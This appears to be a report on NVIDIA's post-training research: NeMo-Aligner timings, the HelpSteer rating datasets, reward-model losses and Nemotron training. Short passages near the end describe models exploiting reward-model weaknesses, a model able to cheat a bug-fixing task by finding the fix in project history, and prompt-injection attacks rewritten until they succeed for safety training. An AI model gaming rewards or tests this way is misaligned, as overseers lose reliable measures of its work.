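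Shen and colleagues measured how much each choice helps by removing one at a time. With a 70-billion-parameter actor and critic on 96 GPUs, a full step took 53.7 seconds. It took 372.2 seconds without TensorRT-LLM, 207.6 without the rearrangement, 169.0 when the software had to prepare the model from scratch, and 82.8 when the two jobs had to wait for each other. These tests compare NeMo-Aligner only with weaker versions of itself, so they don't show how much faster it was than alternatives such as Hugging Face's TRL.

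The timings for different numbers of GPUs show how well it scales:

| Parameters in actor and in critic | Answers per step | GPUs | Seconds per step | Seconds spent writing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 128 | 96 | 53.7 | 35.8 |
| 70 billion | 128 | 192 | 29.8 | 17.5 |
| 70 billion | 1,024 | 192 | 190.4 | 131.3 |
| 70 billion | 1,024 | 384 | 106.8 | 71.7 |
| 70 billion | 1,024 | 768 | 56.9 | 29.9 |
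| 405 billion | 128 | 1,008 | 164.6 | 140.1 |

With 1,024 answers per step, four times as many GPUs made training 3.35 times faster. The speedup was less than fourfold partly because the GPUs in a pipeline sit idle while it fills and empties, and this idle time matters more when each GPU has less work. Generating answers took 85% of the largest model's training time. The model doesn't fit on one machine of eight GPUs, so it needed the slower pipeline arrangement even for generation, and its answers were also more than twice as long in the first few steps.

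Faster training doesn't guarantee a much better model. The 70-billion-parameter model's score on MT-Bench, a test in which another language model grades answers out of ten, rose by only 0.17, from 7.96 to 8.13. Elsewhere in the paper, the team treats a difference of 0.11 on the same test as noise.

Few groups have hundreds of H100s, the NVIDIA chips used in these tests. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, may be the more useful feature for groups with fewer GPUs. With SteerLM, a simpler method that avoids reinforcement learning, LoRA reduced the minimum number of GPUs needed to train a 70-billion-parameter model from 32 to 8 and gave a similar MT-Bench score.

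### NeMo RL and NeMo Gym

NVIDIA has since replaced NeMo-Aligner with NeMo RL, which handles the training, and added NeMo Gym, which provides tasks for models to practise on and ways to score them. The main reason is probably that reinforcement learning changed. NeMo-Aligner was designed for a model to write one answer and a reward model to score it. Developers now also train models on work that a program can check, and on tasks where a model uses tools over many turns before it gets a score.

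Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) illustrates the newer style of training. The company used reinforcement learning to train six specialist models in 13 areas, each with its own way of verifying answers, and then combined their skills in one model. It used GRPO, which doesn't need a critic because it compares several answers to the same prompt. A toolkit built around an actor and a critic doesn't suit this kind of training well.

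NeMo RL is also less tied to NVIDIA's own software. It can load models in Hugging Face's format and generate answers with vLLM, an open-source program that began at UC Berkeley. NVIDIA still benefits if developers run NeMo RL on its GPUs.

When NVIDIA launched Nemotron 3 in December 2025, it said that two outside companies, Prime Intellect and Unsloth, were adding NeMo Gym's tasks to their own training tools. That work was still in progress, so the announcement is weak evidence of how much either company relies on NeMo Gym in 2026. Kuchaiev's part in the new tools is also uncertain, because the Nemotron 3 credits don't list him under post-training software.

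## Post-training language models: human ratings, reward models and Nemotron

Reward models learn from human judgements. Kuchaiev co-wrote the papers on SteerLM and the HelpSteer datasets, in which a small NVIDIA team worked out how to collect these judgements and turn them into scores.

### SteerLM and the first HelpSteer

In 2023 the usual way to train on human judgements was reinforcement learning. SteerLM, published that year by Yi Dong, Kuchaiev and three co-authors, used a form of supervised fine-tuning instead. People score some answers on several qualities, and a model learns to predict those scores. That model then scores a larger set of example answers. A language model learns to write each answer given the request and the answer's scores. After training, a user can ask for the highest score for helpfulness and a middling score for length.

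The first HelpSteer dataset, also from 2023, has more than 37,000 answers, each rated from 0 to 4 on five attributes. Helpfulness is how well the answer does what the user wanted. Correctness covers accuracy and completeness, and coherence is how clear and consistent the answer is. Complexity (how much education the answer assumes) and verbosity (how long it is relative to the question) describe style, so a higher score isn't necessarily better. Only one person rated each answer, and every answer came from the same NVIDIA model.

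### HelpSteer2: fewer ratings, more checks

In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) sought better ratings rather than more of them. They took most of their requests from ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations, and removed ChatGPT's answers. They then collected two new answers to each request from different sources, mostly NVIDIA's own models. About 1,000 annotators in the United States, hired through the data company Scale AI, rated the answers.

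At least three people rated each answer. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more people rated it, and the team kept the three ratings that agreed best. Scale AI had people review every annotation at least twice and removed the work of raters who consistently disagreed with others. The team then dropped the requests where the helpfulness ratings were still more than two points apart, about 10% of the samples. Around half of all annotations were discarded. The final dataset has 10,681 requests with two rated answers each.

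The team measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A four-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement. For helpfulness, kappa rose from 0.465 in the first collection to 0.706 after clearer guidelines and stricter checks, and to 0.791 after the final filter. Some of this rise is automatic, since deleting ratings that disagree raises agreement. Agreement among real users is presumably lower than the final figure. Wang and colleagues also list the all-American annotator pool and English-only text as limitations.

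### From five scores to one reward

To build a reward model, the team added a small output layer to a pretrained language model. This layer turns the model's internal state at the end of an answer into five predicted ratings. Training reduces the squared difference between these predictions and the human ratings. If people rated an answer 3 for helpfulness and the model predicts 2.2, the squared error is 0.8² = 0.64.

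Reinforcement learning needs one number, so the team took a weighted sum. For the 70-billion-parameter reward model it was:

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence + 0.55 × complexity − 0.4 × verbosity

An answer with scores of 3, 4, 4, 2 and 2 gets 7.25. If its verbosity score were 4 instead of 2, it would get 6.45. When the team used the reward model to train other models, they kept the first three terms and dropped the two style terms.

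The team chose these weights by searching for the values that best separated good answers from bad ones on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tests in which a reward model has to score the better of two answers higher. The weights therefore don't reflect anyone's view of what matters in an answer. The team then reported results on the same benchmark, which probably inflates the model's score a little.

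HelpSteer2 produced much better results than older datasets. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 88.8% when trained on HelpSteer2, 73.9% when trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which has more than 160,000 comparisons, and 66.1% when trained on the first HelpSteer. The ratings don't explain the whole difference, because HelpSteer2's answers also came from stronger models. A version built on Nemotron-4 340B reached 92.0%, the top score in June 2024.

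Training a chatbot against a good reward model can still lower its score on some tests. When the team used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, to train a chatbot against the 70-billion-parameter reward model, its score on TruthfulQA fell from 0.60 to 0.56, even though correctness had the largest weight in the reward. TruthfulQA measures whether a model chooses true statements over popular misconceptions. Wang and colleagues suspected that HelpSteer2 had too few multiple-choice questions, the format that TruthfulQA uses. Training directly on better and worse answers, without a reward model, raised the score to 0.63.

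### Ratings or comparisons?

Most other developers asked annotators which of two answers was better. No public dataset had both these preferences and ratings for the same answers, so it was hard to tell which method worked better. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) could compare them because the HelpSteer2 annotators had done both. After rating two answers, the annotators marked one as slightly better, better or much better than the other. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid.

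Comparisons reveal differences that a five-point scale misses. Among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases. But they often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.489. The team again kept the three closest judgements and removed the most contested pairs. They also left out the 22% of pairs where the average preference rounded to zero, for example when two people slightly preferred the first answer and one slightly preferred the second. These steps raised kappa to 0.878 and left 7,118 pairs.

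A reward model for comparisons gives each answer a single score r, and only the gap between the two scores matters. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, the probability that people prefer the chosen answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected))

and training lowers the loss −log P. With a gap of 1, P is 0.731 and the loss is 0.313.

This loss ignores how strongly people preferred the answer. The team's new version multiplies it by the strength m, which is 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better". With a gap of 1 and a strength of 3, the loss is 3 × 0.313 ≈ 0.94, as if the pair appeared three times in the data. An older method subtracts m from the gap instead, which gives a loss of 2.13 here. This pushes the model to make the gap larger than 3, though there is no particular reason why "much better" should mean a gap of 3.

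| Training of the 70-billion-parameter reward model | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| All five ratings | 92.4% |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, ordinary loss | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, strength subtracted from the gap | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, loss multiplied by strength | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with the multiplied loss | 93.7% |
| The same, with extrapolated parameters | 94.1% |

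The best results from ratings and from comparisons were about equally good, and using one after the other was better than using either alone. The extrapolation in the last row moves the parameters further in the direction that the second stage had moved them. Using only the helpfulness rating also did slightly better than using all five ratings, so the other four did not improve this score.

Ratings have a practical advantage because the predicted scores can be interpreted on their own. A 4 means a perfectly helpful answer, so a developer can filter training data by keeping only answers that score above, for example, 3.5. The best comparison model's scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and they are meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same request.

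### REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline

The team then used the 94.1% model to train a chatbot with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992. The chatbot writes k answers to a request, and the reward model scores them. Each answer's *advantage* is its own reward minus the average reward of the others:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards) / (k − 1)

The team used four answers per request. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other three. If the rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 6, the last answer's advantage is 6 − 2 = 4, and the advantages of the first three are −2.67, −1.33 and 0. Training makes each answer more or less likely in proportion to its advantage, so here it strongly encourages the fourth, discourages the first two and leaves the third alone. The reward also includes a penalty for drifting from the original model.

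PPO gets its baseline from a critic model, whose predictions can be wrong, while REINFORCE calculates the baseline with simple arithmetic. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, the original Llama model scored 55.7, the version trained with PPO scored 58.6, and the version trained with REINFORCE scored 85.0.

The answers also became 27% longer, and language-model judges tend to score long answers higher. Length doesn't explain the whole gain, because the score on a test that corrects for it rose from 38.1 to 57.6. However, the judge in these tests was GPT-4-Turbo, and Wang and colleagues warn that it may not be good enough to compare their model with stronger ones such as GPT-4o, which their model had apparently beaten.

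### HelpSteer3 and harder tests

The reward model's score of 94.1% on RewardBench put it ahead of more than 140 others on 1 October 2024. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) called the benchmark "no longer relevant" for the best reward models, because top scores had passed 95% and a model could use irrelevant clues to pick the correct answer. In the maths questions, for example, correct and incorrect answers marked their final results differently.

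They switched to RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is a copy of a good one with an error added, sometimes by changing a single word. The 2024 model scored 70.7%. On the hard questions, where the wrong answer is longer or has more headings, bold text and lists, it scored 48.0%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 comparisons. Just under half cover general requests, and the rest cover science and engineering, 14 programming languages and 13 natural languages other than English. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. Those judging science needed a relevant degree, and those judging code needed experience as software engineers.

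Of the models trained on this data, one trained only on the multilingual comparisons had the best score on RM-Bench, 82.4%. Another, trained on the English comparisons, had the best score, 73.7%, on JudgeBench, which also tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

Answer length strongly affected the English model's scores. It scored a short correct answer above a short wrong one 84.6% of the time, but above a long wrong one only 59.8% of the time. For the multilingual model, the rate fell from 84.7% to 78.3%. Training on the code comparisons alone gave poor results on code questions, probably because the annotators also judged comments and coding style, while the tests only checked whether the program worked.

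One would expect the reward model with the best RM-Bench score to train the best chatbot, but the opposite happened:

| Reward model used for training | RM-Bench | Chatbot's Arena Hard score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama model) | – | 62.4 |
| 2024 model | 70.7% | 80.7 |
| HelpSteer3, English | 79.9% | 87.0 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | 82.4% | 69.8 |

The judge in Arena Hard may favor long answers, as the English model does, in which case part of the 87.0 reflects a shared bias. RM-Bench, with its small planted errors, may miss much of what makes an answer useful. Either way, a reward model's benchmark score is a poor predictor of how well it will train a chatbot.

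### Reward models that write out their judgement

The reward models described so far produce a number without an explanation. In 2024 the team had also used annotators' reasons for their choices to train a model to write a justification before choosing an answer. It scored 88.1% on RewardBench, compared with 90.0% for a version that only named the better answer.

The HelpSteer3 team got better results with reinforcement learning. Their *generative reward model*, which writes a critique and then a score, reached 84.2% on RM-Bench, or 85.5% when the team averaged 32 attempts. The method failed when they started from an ordinary Llama model and worked only with one that had already learned to reason at length. Each judgement takes more than 100 times as much computing as one from an ordinary reward model, which Wang and colleagues considered impractical for reinforcement learning.

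NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model that has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion of them at a time. As the company's models grew more capable, they increasingly exploited weaknesses in reward models, especially smaller ones. Generative reward models helped, but many failures remained, so NVIDIA built a new one from Nemotron 3 Ultra. It compares two answers and can follow written principles, so developers can correct a specific unwanted behavior without retraining the reward model.

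### Answers a program can check

Rewards from checkable answers became a central part of NVIDIA's post-training in 2025. For the maths part of *Llama-Nemotron*, the team collected problems from online forums and had DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, write 16 solutions to each. They kept the solutions that reached the expected answer and trained their own models to imitate them. The post-training dataset has about 33 million examples; 97% are maths or code and 0.1% concern safety.

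After imitation training, the largest Llama-Nemotron model scored 66.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Reinforcement learning on questions with known answers raised its score to 76.0%, above DeepSeek-R1's 71.5%.

HelpSteer still had a role. For open-ended requests, DeepSeek-R1 wrote several answers and the 2024 reward model picked which to keep.

Models can cheat on checkable tasks too. In one kind of training for Nemotron 3 Ultra, the model had to fix a bug in a real software project, and hidden tests checked the result. The correct fix was sometimes available in the project's later history, so NVIDIA deleted that history from the training environment and blocked the commands that could download it again.

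### Learning from many teachers

Nemotron 3 Ultra went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks, from maths and coding to web search and office work. With so many kinds of task, each made up only a small part of any training batch. NVIDIA therefore trained more than ten specialist models, or *teachers*, and combined their skills in a single *student*.

In ordinary distillation a teacher writes answers and the student imitates them. Here the student writes the answer, and the teacher for that kind of task works out how likely it would have been to write each token. The token's score is

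log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

If the student gives a token a probability of 10% and the teacher gives it 40%, the score is ln 4 ≈ 1.39, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 1%, the score is −2.30. Every token gets a score, whereas checking the final answer gives one score for the whole response, which may be tens of thousands of tokens long.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, the student improved from 44.5% to 54.0%, passing its teacher's 50.0%. NVIDIA thinks the student may have picked up useful data-analysis skills from the office-work teacher. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of knowledge and reasoning, the student improved only from 25.6% to 26.7%, while the teacher scored 32.1%. A teacher can only evaluate what the student writes, so it can't help much when the student never tries the right line of reasoning.

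NVIDIA trained another teacher model to decline questions when it was unsure. With its help, the student's score for avoiding made-up answers on a test of factual knowledge rose from 46.3 to 78.7, the best of the seven open models NVIDIA compared. The student improved mainly by declining more often, and it answered only 24.1% of the questions correctly, the second-lowest figure of the seven.

### Helpfulness and safety

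The HelpSteer2 annotators also marked each answer as safe or unsafe, but the reward model has no output for safety. The guidelines include an answer that tells someone with eczema their "body and soul may be tainted", which fails on safety but still gets 1 out of 4 for helpfulness and 3 for coherence. The team excluded unsafe content from the dataset, so the reward model had few examples of dangerous answers to learn from.

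The reward model nevertheless scored about 92% on RewardBench's safety questions, which surprised Wang and colleagues. They suggested that helpful answers also tend to be safe. But the questions mostly test whether the reward model prefers a refusal when a user asks for something harmful. A high score doesn't show how a chatbot trained with the model will behave, let alone whether an AI agent with access to files and email will act safely.

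By 2026 NVIDIA was training for safety separately. Nemotron 3 Ultra was trained on about 135,000 safety examples in seven languages. One of its teacher models specialised in *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a CV or a support ticket. To create this data, one Nemotron model rewrote an attack until it worked on a smaller one. A program then checked whether the model in training carried out the attacker's instruction.

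This is a clear and useful test, though resisting attacks that fooled a smaller model may be weak evidence that a model can resist a determined human attacker. NVIDIA's main comparison with six other open models includes no benchmark for prompt injection or harmful requests, so it doesn't show how much the safety training achieved.

### The case for open data

All three HelpSteer datasets are licensed for commercial use as long as users credit the source. Wang and colleagues argued in the HelpSteer2 paper that companies had few good alternatives, because the older open datasets were too weak for the latest models and many of the better ones used GPT-4's judgements. Providers such as OpenAI forbid customers from using their models' output to build competing models, so a company that trained on such data would run a legal risk. Meta had released its Llama models but said little about the preference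 data behind them.

The team removed ChatGPT's answers and trained a separate model to fill in the missing half of longer conversations. For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA signed an agreement with the French company Mistral to publish answers from two of Mistral's models.

The HelpSteer2 paper briefly notes that malicious users can also train powerful models on its openly released data, and it recommends protective software such as NVIDIA's own NeMo Guardrails. This software helps a company that wants to run a safe service, but someone with bad intentions can leave it out.

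Like NVIDIA's free software, open data may help the company sell chips. The HelpSteer papers are joint work from a company and don't include Kuchaiev's personal views on openness or the risks of advanced AI.
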